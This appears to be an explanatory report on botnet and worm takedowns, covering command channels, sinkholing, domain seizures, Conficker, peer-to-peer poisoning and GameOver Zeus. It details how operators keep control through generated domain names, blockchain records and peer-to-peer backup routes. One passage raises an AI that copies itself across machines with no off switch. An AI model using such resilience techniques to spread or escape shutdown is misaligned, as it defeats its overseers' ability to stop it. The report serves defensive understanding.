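# Botnet takedowns, botnet recovery and the difficulty of eradicating self-replicating software

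## What botnets and worms are, and what a takedown tries to do

A botnet is a set of machines that one person or group, called the operator, can control together remotely through malicious software (malware). Each infected machine, or bot, might be an office computer, a web server, a home router or a cheap television box. It usually keeps doing its ordinary work, so its owner typically doesn't know it is infected, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Orders and software updates reach the bots through the command channel. A takedown is a coordinated attempt to stop a botnet by technical means, legal means or both.

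### How a machine becomes a bot

Many infections start when someone opens a malicious file or web page. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) traced the whole sequence for Torpig, a program that stole bank and card details from Windows computers in the late 2000s. The attackers first altered pages on legitimate but poorly secured websites. When someone visited such a page, the browser fetched a script from the attackers' server, and the script tried a series of attacks on flaws in the browser and its add-ons. If one worked, the computer downloaded an installer, which wrote a program called Mebroot into the part of the hard disk that a computer reads before loading its operating system.

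Mebroot contacted its own server every two hours, and through that server its operators could add, replace or delete other programs on the machine. It did no harm by itself, but its operators used it to install Torpig. Riehle's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* explains that malware whose main job is to install other malware is called a loader or dropper, and that it commonly arrives in email attachments.

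Some devices can be infected without anyone making a mistake. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the Kimwolf botnet had more than two million devices, and that about two-thirds of them were Android television boxes that came with no security or authentication.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines a worm as malware that can spread between systems without the attacker having to break into each one separately. This covers many early email worms, which mailed themselves to everyone in a person's address book once that person opened an attachment. In the strict sense, a worm spreads without anyone's help. A copy finds a machine with a suitable flaw and installs itself there, and the new copy then does the same. Ordinary emailed malware doesn't spread from the machines it infects, so a campaign ends when the criminals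 stop sending it. A worm can keep spreading after its author has lost interest, because every copy can infect more machines. Some worms also build botnets, as Conficker did from 2008, but other botnets, such as Torpig's, were built without a worm.

### What botnets earn

Theft is the most direct source of income. In ten days Torpig's bots sent in the login details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, along with 1,660 card numbers. The security company Symantec had reported criminal-market prices of $10 to $1,000 for a bank account and ten cents to $25 for a card. Using those prices, Stone-Gross and colleagues valued the stolen data at between $83,000 and $8.3 million. The range is that wide mostly because nobody knew what the data would sell for. The data also carried one of twelve labels, which the researchers took to be the names of different paying customers.

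Other operators sell the use of the infected machines. Bots can send spam or relay a criminal's traffic, and household addresses work well for this because few are on blocklists. Of the 10,000 addresses that the Torpig researchers saw most often, only about 2.5 percent appeared on a leading list of spam sources. Bots can also carry out distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that real visitors cannot get through. Kimwolf and three other botnets of cameras, video recorders, routers and similar devices had infected a total of more than three million machines by March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Their operators rented out access, and the customers launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, sometimes demanding money from the victims.

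Access to one well-chosen computer can be worth more than a flood of traffic from a million less valuable ones. The group behind the Gootloader malware sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) links Gootloader to attacks on at least 44 American victims and about $28.8 million in losses.

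### Three layouts of the command channel

In the simplest layout, every bot contacts one central server or a handful of them. The malware contains either the server's numerical internet address or a domain name, which the internet's naming system translates into a numerical address. The botnet works only while the server stays online and any domain name it uses still points there, so it depends on a hosting company and on the registrar that sold the name.

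Some botnets use a domain generation algorithm, code in each bot that turns the current date into a list of domain names to try, so they do not rely on any single name. Torpig's bots first tried a name that changed every week, with the endings .com, .net and .biz in turn, then a name that changed every day, and finally a few names fixed in their settings. Every bot computed the same list, so the operators needed to own only one name on it, but they had to buy that name before anybody else did. This design also depends on the bots being able to tell the operator's server from an impostor's.

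Bots in a peer-to-peer botnet pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to seize. Each bot keeps a list of other infected machines and periodically checks that they are still there. Most bots sit behind routers or firewalls that block incoming connections, so the minority that can be reached from outside carry the traffic. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes this arrangement in Sality, a botnet that lasted more than twenty years. The botnet depends on the lists because a bot whose list contains no genuine peers receives no orders.

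### Three aims of a takedown

A takedown can interrupt the harm, cut the operator off from the bots, or remove the copies of the malware. Announcements tend to use "disrupted" and "dismantled" for all three, although success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Of a takedown's aims, interrupting the harm is the easiest to achieve and the least likely to last. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the security laboratory XLab, records that unknown parties disabled the Kimwolf botnet's command domains at least three times in late 2025. One domain stopped working on December 4. Two days later a new version of the malware appeared with six new domains, and on December 9 the botnet took part in an attack of nearly 30 terabits per second, close to the largest on record. After another domain was disabled on December 10, the operators began publishing their server's address through a record on the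 Ethereum blockchain, which no registrar can suspend, and boasted that they had hundreds of spare servers.

To cut off the operator, defenders must close every route back to the bots. They usually redirect the bots to a sinkhole, a server the defenders run, where the bots can report in but receive no orders. In August 2026 CrowdStrike, a security company, and police in several countries did this to the Sality botnet. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) relayed the company's view that the botnet was beyond recovery, meaning that its operator could not regain control. The machines were still infected, and CrowdStrike warned that malware already on them "remains active and should be removed."

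Removal is the only one of the three aims that deals with the software itself. In the Gootloader operation of November 2026, American authorities and their partners deleted the malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress websites, with a court's permission. The U.S. Department of Justice said the malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. For infected systems outside the court-authorized clean-up, the method was to find each machine, tell its owner and help clean it, which was slower and depended on other people.

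### Who takes part

Few organizations can do all of this alone. Police and prosecutors can arrest people and ask a judge for warrants to seize servers and domain names. Hosting and cloud companies control the servers. Registrars control the domain names, along with the registries that keep the master list for each ending, such as .com. Security firms analyze the malware to learn how the bots get their orders. Internet providers can then identify infected customers, because a sinkhole records an address and only the provider knows which customer was using it.

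In the March 2026 operation against Kimwolf and three other botnets, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted at the same time, and the U.S. Department of Justice thanked twenty private organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Google, PayPal and Sony's games business. Another was the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that takes part in most recent takedowns and passes lists of infected addresses to internet providers and national response teams. National response teams also passed on the warnings after the operation against the Emotet botnet, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*.

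Cooperation can be poor. Stone-Gross and colleagues thought registrars were in the best position to act against malware that relies on domain names, but found that most lacked the resources, incentives or culture to do so. Finding the right person to talk to at one registrar took several days. Volunteers and academics have still achieved a good deal without police powers. The Torpig researchers, a university group in Santa Barbara, began by buying domain names.

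### Counting bots

Torpig's operators did not register all their weekly domain names in advance. The researchers worked out the algorithm that generated the names, bought the .com and .net ones for the three weeks from January 25, 2009, and set up a server whose replies the bots accepted as genuine. The server only acknowledged what the bots sent. The team decided against sending even a blank settings file because it feared unexpected effects on a critical computer, such as a hospital server.

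The researchers controlled the botnet for ten days. On February 4, the operators used Mebroot's separate channel, which the researchers had never controlled, to distribute a new version of Torpig with a different algorithm. The team estimated that another 49,294 machines had become infected in the meantime. The sinkhole temporarily kept stolen data from the thieves, but it did not remove Torpig from infected machines or prevent new infections.

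Researchers who observed the Torpig botnet for ten days got an unusually good count of its bots. In most botnets, an outside observer can see only the internet addresses that bots connect from. Torpig's bots also sent an identifier, which the malware derived from the machine's hard disk. A few machines shared an identifier, so the researchers used details such as the operating system to tell them apart. They then subtracted 114 visitors that looked like other researchers. Over the ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, but the researchers counted only about 182,800 bots, an average of almost seven addresses per bot.

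Counting addresses overstates the number of bots mainly because many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses. One bot used 694 of them in ten days. Counting addresses can also miss bots, since all the machines in a home or office may share one public address. In one group that the researchers could check, 9,336 bots shared 2,753 addresses. The two errors do not cancel out, and they vary by country. Italy had more than twice as many infected addresses as the United States (383,077 against 158,209) but fewer bots (46,508 against 54,627).

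A botnet's size can mean its footprint, the number of machines it has infected over some period, or its live population, the number online at the same moment. Torpig's live population averaged 48,532, about a quarter of its ten-day footprint. In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues had already complained that estimates of botnet size diverged widely and even contradicted each other.

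Researchers often reduce the error from changing addresses by counting over an hour or less. This worked well for Torpig, whose hourly address counts were only slightly above the number of bots, but an hourly count misses every machine that is switched off at the time. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, by Böck, Levin and colleagues, proposed a correction for longer periods. If a provider changes each customer's address every *d* days and the observation lasts *T* days, one machine will appear, on average, under (*d* + *T*)/*d* addresses. With daily changes and a week of observation, each machine appears under eight addresses on average, because the week usually begins and ends partway through the time an address is in use. In that case, 800 addresses indicate about 100 machines. The method makes this calculation separately for each provider, using measurements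 of how long its addresses last. Over 28 days of data on Mirai, a botnet of household devices, its estimate was 69 percent more accurate than those of earlier techniques. It still counts machines that share an address as one.

Published reports seldom distinguish addresses from machines so carefully. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) cites figures from Europol, the European Union's police agency, of up to one million infected machines at Sality's peak and more than 11 million addresses over its lifetime. Kapko reports the 11 million as devices. CrowdStrike put the network it disrupted at just over 15,000 machines.

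A falling count is also poor evidence that machines are clean. XLab had taken over one of the Kimwolf botnet's command domains and saw about 1.83 million addresses there on December 4, 2025, partly because Kimwolf lost other domains that day, which sent more bots to this one. The daily count soon fell to around 200,000 because the operators had moved their bots to new servers, where XLab could no longer see them.

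An AI system that could set up working copies of itself on other people's machines, with no central server, might also have no off switch. Efforts to remove botnets and worms are the best-documented attempts to get rid of software like that.

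## Seizing domain names and servers

When bots take their orders from a central server, defenders can cut off the operator without touching the infected machines by taking over either the server or the domain name that leads to it. The malware keeps running and trying to contact the operator, but it now reaches a server that someone else controls.

### The steps of a takedown

Defenders start by listing the botnet's servers and domain names. They run samples of the malware on isolated computers and record every address it tries to reach. They also search passive DNS records, which are logs of the IP addresses each domain name pointed to in the past. If a botnet switches from one name to another but keeps the same server, defenders can use these logs to link the two names.

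Next they need the hosting companies, registrars and registries to act. Some do so on request, while others insist on a court order.

All the changes have to happen at nearly the same time, because an operator can use any route that still works to send the bots new addresses. In the 2014 operation against GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking details, registries redirected the names that the malware's domain generation algorithm produced, American internet providers blocked them, and police seized servers in 11 countries, according to a presentation by Britain's National Crime Agency (2014).

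Secrecy matters because operators who expect a seizure can move their servers first. ITPro's *The war on botnets* describes DNS Changer, malware that made infected computers look up every domain name through the criminals' servers. The Estonian company behind it, Rove Digital, had moved servers before when it sensed that police were closing in. This time a court let the authorities act without warning. They raided data centers in Chicago and New York and replaced the criminals' servers with clean ones, so that the victims' computers could still find websites.

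To sinkhole a domain name, the registry changes its record of which name server answers queries about that name. The new name server belongs to the defenders and gives out the address of their sinkhole. A bot that looks up the name then connects to the sinkhole as it would have connected to the operator's server, often with an ordinary web request. The sinkhole logs the time, the bot's address and whatever the bot sends. The change takes time to reach every bot because internet providers temporarily store old answers.

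Defenders have to keep control of the domain names for as long as infected machines try to connect to them. Police dismantled Avalanche, a hosting platform for many kinds of malware, in late 2016. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* records that the foundation was still sinkholing more than 20 Avalanche malware strains in May 2019.

Defenders can lose control of the domain names they seize. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of Spanish origin, regained theirs by bribing a registrar. *With great power comes great responsibility*, a paper on the risks of botnet takedowns, recounts how they then used more than a million recaptured PCs to flood the website of Defence Intelligence, a Canadian security company that had worked against them. The attack also took out the networks of a university and several government agencies in Ottawa, which used the same internet provider.

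### Civil court orders

Microsoft used a civil suit to have domain names seized without waiting for a criminal case. In February 2010 it sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a spam botnet. A federal court in Virginia heard only Microsoft's side and kept the case sealed. It ordered VeriSign, the registry for .com, to switch off 277 domain names, and the operators learned of the suit only after losing them.

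A company can bring such a suit because the botnet harms its business and its customers. Google did so in its *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2021) against the operators of the Glupteba botnet. The complaint names two men in Russia and fifteen unknown "Does", and relies on laws against computer intrusion, racketeering and trademark misuse. Defendants like these can ignore an American court, but an order can still work even if nobody ever finds them, because registries and hosting companies within the court's jurisdiction have to obey it.

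Redirecting domain names would not have stopped Rustock, another spam botnet, because its bots contacted servers by numerical address. Microsoft therefore needed a different kind of order, and in March 2011 it got permission to have the servers themselves seized. U.S. Marshals took servers from five hosting providers in seven American cities, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011). ITPro reported a massive drop in spam afterwards.

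These orders give a private company considerable power. In 2012 a court let Microsoft take over the name service for all of 3322.org, a domain whose subdomains served many botnets. The order also covered names "later determined to be associated with malware activity." Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013), in *Beheading Hydras*, objected that such a clause removes the protection a court is supposed to provide. They wanted a standing arbitration procedure instead, like the one used for trademark disputes over domain names.

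### Conficker and the race for names

The longest contest over domain names began with Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Defenders had just lost a smaller contest over the Srizbi spam botnet, whose operators lost their servers when the hosting company McColo went offline that month. The security company FireEye registered the domain names that Srizbi's bots would try next, but the money ran out after about two weeks and the operators regained control of the botnet.

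Like Torpig, Conficker had a domain generation algorithm. Its first version, A, produced 250 names a day with the endings .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Each bot tried that day's names every three hours. Version B, released on December 29, generated its own 250 names and added three more endings, including China's .cn.

Researchers easily worked out the algorithm Conficker used to generate domain names, so they could calculate the list for any future day and register the names first. This could stop Conficker's author from using those domains to control the bots, but researchers could not send the bots their own commands because Conficker accepted only code signed with the author's private key.

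At first one small company, Support Intelligence, did much of this at its own expense. It was registering 500 names a day, enough to cover both lists. On January 28, 2009, it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system. ICANN waived its fees, and at a meeting in Atlanta the following week the registries for the five original endings agreed to block the names themselves. Three companies ran all five, which made the job much easier. China's registry also agreed quickly.

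This informal alliance became the Conficker Working Group. When it announced itself on February 12, it had secured every Conficker domain name for the next ten days.

The author responded within days with a revised version of B, identified on February 16, that could receive updates without contacting any particular domain name. Version C followed within weeks and was programmed to generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, under more than 100 endings, most of them national ones such as .hn for Honduras. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the U.S. Department of Homeland Security commissioned, says the working group had less than three weeks to organize a response.

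ICANN had never tried to reach all of those national registries in an emergency. Its staff gave each one a list of the names it would need to block, but some of the staff's contact details for the registries were wrong. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it, and others wanted a court order before they would act. Piscitello (2010) pointed out in *Conficker Summary and Review* that even a one-day delay for a court order is a problem when the list changes every day. Most registries cooperated in the end.

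The group also had to check whether the names it was blocking already belonged to someone. One name on the list for March 13 belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of bots might have overloaded its site that day, so the airline redirected the address to one of the group's sinkholes. In a few cases the group shut down a legitimate site by mistake and had to restore it.

Many members were volunteers with full-time jobs, and they made mistakes. On March 10 and 17 they failed to register names that bots running the older versions were due to try, and more machines upgraded to C. The Rendon Group's study gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another. In all, nearly a million computers upgraded to C.

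April 1 passed without incident, with all of version C's domain names blocked. About a week later, the author sent out another version, E, through C's peer-to-peer route for signed files, which didn't need those names. E installed fake antivirus software and Waledac, the spam program whose domain names Microsoft seized ten months later. E deleted itself on May 3 but left C in place.

### Why the numbers favored the author

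The defenders had to hold every name every day because the author needed only one working name on one day. The yearly totals show how much work version C created.

| Version | Names per day | Endings | Names per year | Share of bots that try a given name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 5 | 91,250 | All |
| B | 250 | 8 | 91,250 | All |
| C | 50,000 | About 110 | 18,250,000 | 1 percent |

Registering C's names at one dollar each would have cost more than $18 million a year, while the author could have tried again by buying one name. The campaign was possible only because registries blocked names in bulk, mostly at no charge.

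The number of names also made mistakes more likely. Suppose that defenders have a small chance *p* of missing each name, independently of the others. Their chance of holding all *N* names is then (1 − *p*)^*N*. If they miss one name in a million on average, they have about an 83 percent chance of missing none in a year of A and B. For C, they should expect to miss about 18 names a year, and their chance of missing none is roughly one in 84 million.

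Each bot running C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, as the last column of the table shows, and this helped the defenders. If each bot picked its 500 at random, the author could have used one missed name to reach only about 1 percent of them that day, and would have needed about 69 names to reach half. With one missed name for A or B, the author could have reached every online bot running that version. This is one reason to take seriously the view of many group members that blocking the older versions mattered more. It also supports the suspicion of some members that the 50,000 names were a decoy to wear them out while the author relied on the peer-to-peer route.

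### What the campaign achieved

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group, and nearly all counted it as a success that the author had not gained control of the botnet. That claim is fair for the computers still running versions A and B, which received no known updates after March 2009. It is less accurate for version C, which the author used in April to install other criminals' software.

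It is also hard to know how much of the success came from the blocking. The author did not seem to try very hard, and may have been scared off by the publicity. Several members thought that a determined author would have found a gap in the blocking.

The members said the group's biggest failure was in cleaning infected machines, and one called this an "absolute failure." A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had version A or B, and many stayed infected for years. Some members thought the group should have started contacting internet providers much earlier, while one said cleaning was impossible and the group should never have taken it on. Nobody had identified the worm's author, despite a $250,000 reward from Microsoft.

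The group also had no plan for ending the blocking. Nearly all the national registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some later said they would no longer help with version C. Even without fees, the work took up their staff's time. By the time of the study, the group had blocked several million names and was still blocking tens of thousands a day. Piscitello concluded that the method does not scale, because a malware author can add domain names and endings far more easily than defenders can add registries.

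### How complete were other takedowns?

People often judged takedowns by changes in spam volume, which can be misleading. Spam fell by as much as two-thirds after McColo went offline, then returned to normal as botnets moved to other hosts. Nadji and colleagues built a system called rza to measure takedowns more directly by looking for domain names that a takedown had missed.

The system starts with the domain names in the court order. It uses passive DNS records to find the servers those names pointed to in the week before the takedown, and then every other name that pointed to the same servers. It discards known sinkholes and the 10,000 most popular websites. Many innocent names remain because unrelated sites often share a server, so the researchers concentrated on two smaller groups, the names that known malware had contacted and the names that an automated reputation system had scored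 poorly.

They then counted how often computers looked up the names in each group and divided the typical daily count by the count for the names that the takedown had targeted. A ratio well above one suggests that the takedown did not target some active malicious names.

| Takedown | Ratio for names contacted by malware | Ratio for names with a poor reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, 2011 | 0.91 | 5.69 |
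| Zeus, 2012 | 0.98 | 3.92 |
| 3322.org, 2012 | 13.82 | 18.96 |

The 3322.org operation did badly on both counts. Microsoft redirected the subdomains it thought were malicious, but the servers behind them had many other names, some outside 3322.org. The takedown even improved service for the malicious subdomains it missed, because they now had a professionally run name server.

The case against the other two takedowns depends on the reputation score, which is less reliable. When the researchers repeated the Zeus analysis with a different collection of DNS records, the reputation ratio dropped from 3.92 to 1.01, which would mean the takedown had missed almost nothing. But the Zeus operation did interfere with a sinkhole that someone else was already running.

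A takedown can look complete and still fail, as happened with Kelihos. Lookups of the targeted domain names stopped on the day of the takedown, but the malware had a peer-to-peer backup, and new variants soon appeared. A group of companies later shut down a second version, Kelihos.B, but a very similar network replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013).

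Nadji and colleagues also looked for backup routes by simulating a takedown. They ran each malware sample on a test machine and either broke its connections or reported that the domain names it looked up did not exist. They did this once for a set time and once for twice as long. Malware with no backup kept trying the same names. If it tried some extra names but no more in the longer run, it had a fixed list of spares. If the longer run kept producing new names or addresses, it had a domain generation algorithm or a peer-to-peer network. The method correctly classified 97 percent of 595 samples whose behavior the researchers already knew.

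They applied it to 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. Twenty-five had no backup, 17 had a fixed list of spare names, two had a domain generation algorithm and one had a peer-to-peer network. The paper reports that 42 had no contingency plan. It counts a fixed list as none because defenders who find the list can seize those names too.

So most operators had not used the defenses that made Conficker so difficult, and seizing names could probably have disabled their botnets. However, the test covers only what is in the malware, so it would miss a separate loader like the one Torpig's operators used to recover their bots. In his dissertation, *Understanding DNS-based criminal infrastructure for informing takedowns* (2015), Nadji still complained that takedowns lacked technical rigor and that nobody had an independent way to measure their success. He and two of his coauthors returned to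 the subject in *Still Beheading Hydras* (2017).

### Addresses that no registry can seize

An operator can also publish a server's address where nobody can delete it. Glupteba, which had infected more than a million devices by Google's estimate, used the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions. Thousands of computers keep copies of this record, and no administrator can remove an entry.

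Glupteba's bots normally found their servers through ordinary domain names. If the servers stopped responding, the malware looked up the latest transaction from Bitcoin wallets whose addresses were written into its code. Bitcoin allows a sender to attach up to 80 bytes of data to a transaction, and Glupteba's operators used this space for a new domain name in encrypted form. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* describes the data as 12 bytes to start the decryption, then the encrypted name, then 16 bytes to check that nobody has altered it. That leaves up to 52 bytes for the name.

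The decryption keys were in the malware, so Google could also read the messages. It could then ask a registrar to suspend the new name, but the operators could publish another for the price of a transaction and a domain name. Defenders were worse off than with Conficker, whose names they could calculate months in advance. They could not know Glupteba's next name until the operators published it, and by then the bots could read it too.

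In December 2021 Google and several internet companies, including Cloudflare, took down Glupteba's servers and put warning pages in front of its domain names. Google had already removed about 63 million Google Docs files that had helped to spread the malware. It warned that the operators would probably try to recover through the blockchain. The Record's *Google disrupts Glupteba botnet, files lawsuit against two Russians* (2021) reported that the operators could still control the infected machines.

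Vumetric's *Glupteba Botnet Continues to Thrive Despite Google's Attempts to Disrupt It* (2022) reports that the operators returned in June 2022 with a larger campaign and that the botnet was still active that December. The operators had kept their botnet, but Google had said only that its actions would "materially affect" them, and about six months of reduced activity is consistent with that.

More recent malware uses other blockchains in the same way, as Kimwolf did with Ethereum. GlassWorm, which researchers found in October 2025 inside add-ons for code editors, read its server's address from notes attached to Solana transactions.

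In all of these cases the blockchain holds only directions to a server, so defenders can still seize the server if they find a cooperative host or a court with authority over it. Many operators still use ordinary domain names instead. Spamhaus (2026), an organization that tracks spam and malware, found that the number of domain names used to control botnets rose almost across the board in the second half of 2025, including at several Western registrars.

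## Breaking up peer-to-peer botnets

In March 2012 Microsoft got a court order to seize 147 domain names and some servers that criminals used to run Zeus and related banking malware. According to Sophos, one version of Zeus was unaffected because its bots got their orders from one another. To stop a peer-to-peer botnet like this, defenders have to join it and corrupt the information its bots use to find each other.

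### How the bots stay in touch

Each bot keeps a list of other bots, called its peer list. A new copy of the malware comes with a few addresses and requests more from the bots at those addresses. Waledac's bots checked their peers every 30 seconds, while Sality's do so every 40 minutes. Bots drop peers that are no longer available and add new ones, so the network repairs itself as people switch off their computers or remove the malware.

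In a peer-to-peer botnet, the operator gives an order to a few publicly reachable bots. Other bots pick it up the next time they check in, then pass it on. Most operators sign each order with a private key, as Conficker's author did. Every bot has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. Storm, an early peer-to-peer botnet that appeared in 2007, had no such protection, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could install programs on its bots.

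Signatures protect the orders but not the peer lists. To stay in the network, a bot has to accept addresses from peers it cannot verify. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues pointed out in *SoK: P2PWNED* (2013) that verifying members securely would require a central authority that every bot trusts, and a peer-to-peer network is meant to work without one. A password hidden in the malware would not help, because researchers can extract it from any copy they capture.

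### Filling the lists with false entries

Defenders first reverse-engineer the malware to learn the botnet's protocol. They then write a program that uses this protocol to join the network and get bots to replace genuine peer addresses with false ones.

The attack has to replace almost all the addresses with false ones, because a bot needs only one genuine contact to receive a signed order or a fresh list of peers. Suppose each bot has *k* addresses and a fraction *f* of all addresses are false, spread at random. The chance that a bot still has at least one genuine contact is 1 − *f*^*k*. With 50 addresses per bot and 95 percent of them false, about 92 percent of bots still have a genuine contact. This falls to about 39 percent when 99 percent of addresses are false, and to about 5 percent when 99.9 percent are.

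Publicly reachable bots are especially hard to isolate. Even if defenders wipe such a bot's peer list, other bots still know its address and will soon contact it. When Rossow and colleagues tried this on single bots, the reachable ones recovered quickly. A bot behind a firewall can stay isolated forever unless it has a backup route, because other bots can't contact it first.

The false entries can point to dead addresses or to sinkholes. Dead addresses give the operator nothing to attack, but the defenders can no longer observe the bots or change their approach later. Rossow and colleagues preferred sinkholes because sinkholes record which machines still need cleaning.

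### Testing the botnets of 2012

In November 2012 the same researchers mapped all eleven peer-to-peer botnets they knew to be active. These belonged to four families: Zeus, Sality, Kelihos (a spam botnet) and ZeroAccess (a loader). The researchers also built prototype attacks and tried them on the live networks, but did not attempt a full takedown.

The researchers mapped the networks with crawlers and sensors. A crawler requests a peer list from one bot, then from every bot on that list, and so on, but only publicly reachable bots reply. A sensor is a false peer that waits for bots to contact it, so it can also detect bots behind firewalls. The researchers introduced their sensors three weeks in advance to give them time to spread through the peer lists.

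The table adds up the separate networks within each family. Its first two columns of figures are counts of internet addresses over 24 hours, and such counts overstate the number of machines.

| Botnet | Found by crawler | Found by sensor | Peer-list entries one message could replace | Backup route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, version 3 | 15,017 | Not measured | All | Domain names that led to other bots |
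| ZeroAccess, version 2 | 1,154,329 | 1,403,749 | 16 | None |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 | 10 | 1,000 generated domain names a week |
| Sality | 24,464 | 1,007,899 | 1 | None |

None of the botnets hid well from a sensor, but a crawler could miss most of a botnet's addresses. It found fewer than 3 percent of the Sality addresses that the sensor found, because Sality's bots share only the addresses of publicly reachable peers. Zeus also slowed the crawler by blocking any address that sent too many requests.

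The botnets differed in how well they resisted false peer-list entries, and Kelihos was the easiest to attack. Its bots accepted peer lists they had not asked for and preferred the most recent entries, so a single message could replace a bot's whole list. Researchers had already sinkholed two earlier versions this way. The main work was keeping up with the operator's frequent changes to the protocol and encryption.

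With Zeus, the researchers could overwrite a peer-list entry by sending a message with that peer's identifier. They could reach bots behind firewalls by answering the bots' requests for new peers with false ones. But a Zeus bot that went seven days without an update would try a set of fixed addresses and then its generated domain names. The operators could regain control of their bots through these routes unless defenders blocked them too.

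Sality had no backup route, but its peer lists were much harder to corrupt. Each bot scored its peers by how reliably they answered, and new entries could replace only those with low scores. The researchers' sinkholes earned high scores by following the protocol exactly, and many bots behind firewalls added them. Removing the genuine peers was harder. The one method the researchers found was to send a bot a message that appeared to come from a genuine peer but gave the wrong port number, so that the peer's entry no longer worked. This did not work on bots behind firewalls, which ignore unsolicited messages. The researchers called Sality's design "extremely resilient to sinkholing."

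### ZeroAccess: taking down only part of a network

ZeroAccess should have been fairly easy to break up. Each bot kept the 256 peers with the most recent timestamps, and anyone could send it false entries with fresh timestamps. Version 2 even accepted peer lists it had not requested, so Rossow and colleagues considered the attack "almost trivial".

Keeping the false entries in place was harder. Genuine bots announced themselves constantly, and a new entry typically lasted only a few seconds before another replaced it, so defenders had to keep flooding the botnet with their own announcements. The announcements could not directly reach bots behind firewalls, although the researchers expected the sinkhole addresses to spread to them over time. Defenders also had to deal with seven separate ZeroAccess networks.

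On October 1, 2013, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security company Symantec had taken down "a sizeable chunk" of ZeroAccess. That cut many bots off from the operators, but a peer-to-peer botnet that loses some of its bots still works. The operators can also learn from the attack and send the remaining bots a signed update that fixes the weakness, as the operators of the peer-to-peer version of Zeus did repeatedly.

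### GameOver Zeus

That version, known as GameOver Zeus, appeared in September 2011. The FBI estimated the losses from its bank fraud at more than $100 million. It also installed CryptoLocker, an early and very damaging ransomware program. Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian who used the nickname Slavik, wrote GameOver Zeus.

Several attempts to break up the GameOver ZeuS botnet failed. One of the experts who finally succeeded told Krebs on Security (2014), anonymously, that the researchers had not known during the first attack about a layer of relays through which the bots could still reach the operators after losing their peers. The operators also had a special version of the malware that recorded what happened on the network. Sandee (2015) writes in *GameOver ZeuS* that they used it to study each attack, usually stopped the attack quickly, and then changed the malware so that the same attack would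 not work again. The expert said that in making some of these changes the operators "clearly overreacted" and added features that the defenders later used against them.

After two and a half years of study, the defenders attacked all the routes together on Friday, May 30, 2014. Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, describe three parts of the attack:

- **Peer lists.** The defenders replaced the genuine peers in each bot's list with sinkholes. This stopped bots from passing updates to one another, but they could still send stolen data and receive commands through the relays.
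- **Relays.** These were infected machines that the operators had promoted to carry traffic. Each bot kept a list of up to 20 and moved to another only when its current relay, or the server behind it, stopped responding. It was therefore not enough to add false relays to the list. The defenders also needed internet providers to help make the real ones unreachable.
- **Backup domain names.** The defenders calculated the names in advance and pointed them to their own web server. A bot that lost all its peers and turned to these names received a new peer list full of sinkholes.

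The relays were victims' computers, so seizing them would have achieved little. Police seized servers further back, and CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains that disabling these servers kept the operators from recovering the botnet in the first few hours. A federal court in Pittsburgh authorized the replacement server and ordered internet providers to block the backup domain names ending in .ru, which were outside American control.

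More than 300,000 computers were out of the criminals' hands by the end of the weekend, according to a speech by the U.S. Department of Justice (2014). The criminals did not recover the network, but accounts differ on whether they tried. The Department said they attempted countermeasures "in real time," while one expert interviewed by Krebs on Security was surprised that they "didn't fight back."

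Estimates of its size vary widely. Sandee gives an average of about 200,000 active infections at any time, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* cites estimates of 500,000 to a million infected computers. Some of that gap exists because infected machines are not all online at once. CrowdStrike's figure of more than two million, published within a week of the operation, is hard to reconcile with either. The company had tried to remove duplicates, but noted that other researchers' monitoring tools had filled the network with strange data.

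According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*, all or nearly all the active bots were contacting only the replacement server by July, and the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent. The operation had therefore almost completely cut off the operators within six weeks, but more than two-thirds of the infections remained. The National Crime Agency reported a larger drop in Britain by a rougher measure, with the number of British addresses reaching the sinkhole falling by two-thirds alongside a "massive uptake" of antivirus tools.

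A new version arrived in spam on July 10. Its creators had replaced the peer-to-peer network with central servers and a new domain generation algorithm, which produced 1,000 domain names a day. Dell SecureWorks (2014) took over one of those domains, and only 177 infected machines contacted it in twelve hours. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* gave a more worrying account, but the variant soon disappeared. Sandee thought Bogachev had probably given the code away as a distraction. The new version had to infect machines from scratch because the defenders still controlled the old network.

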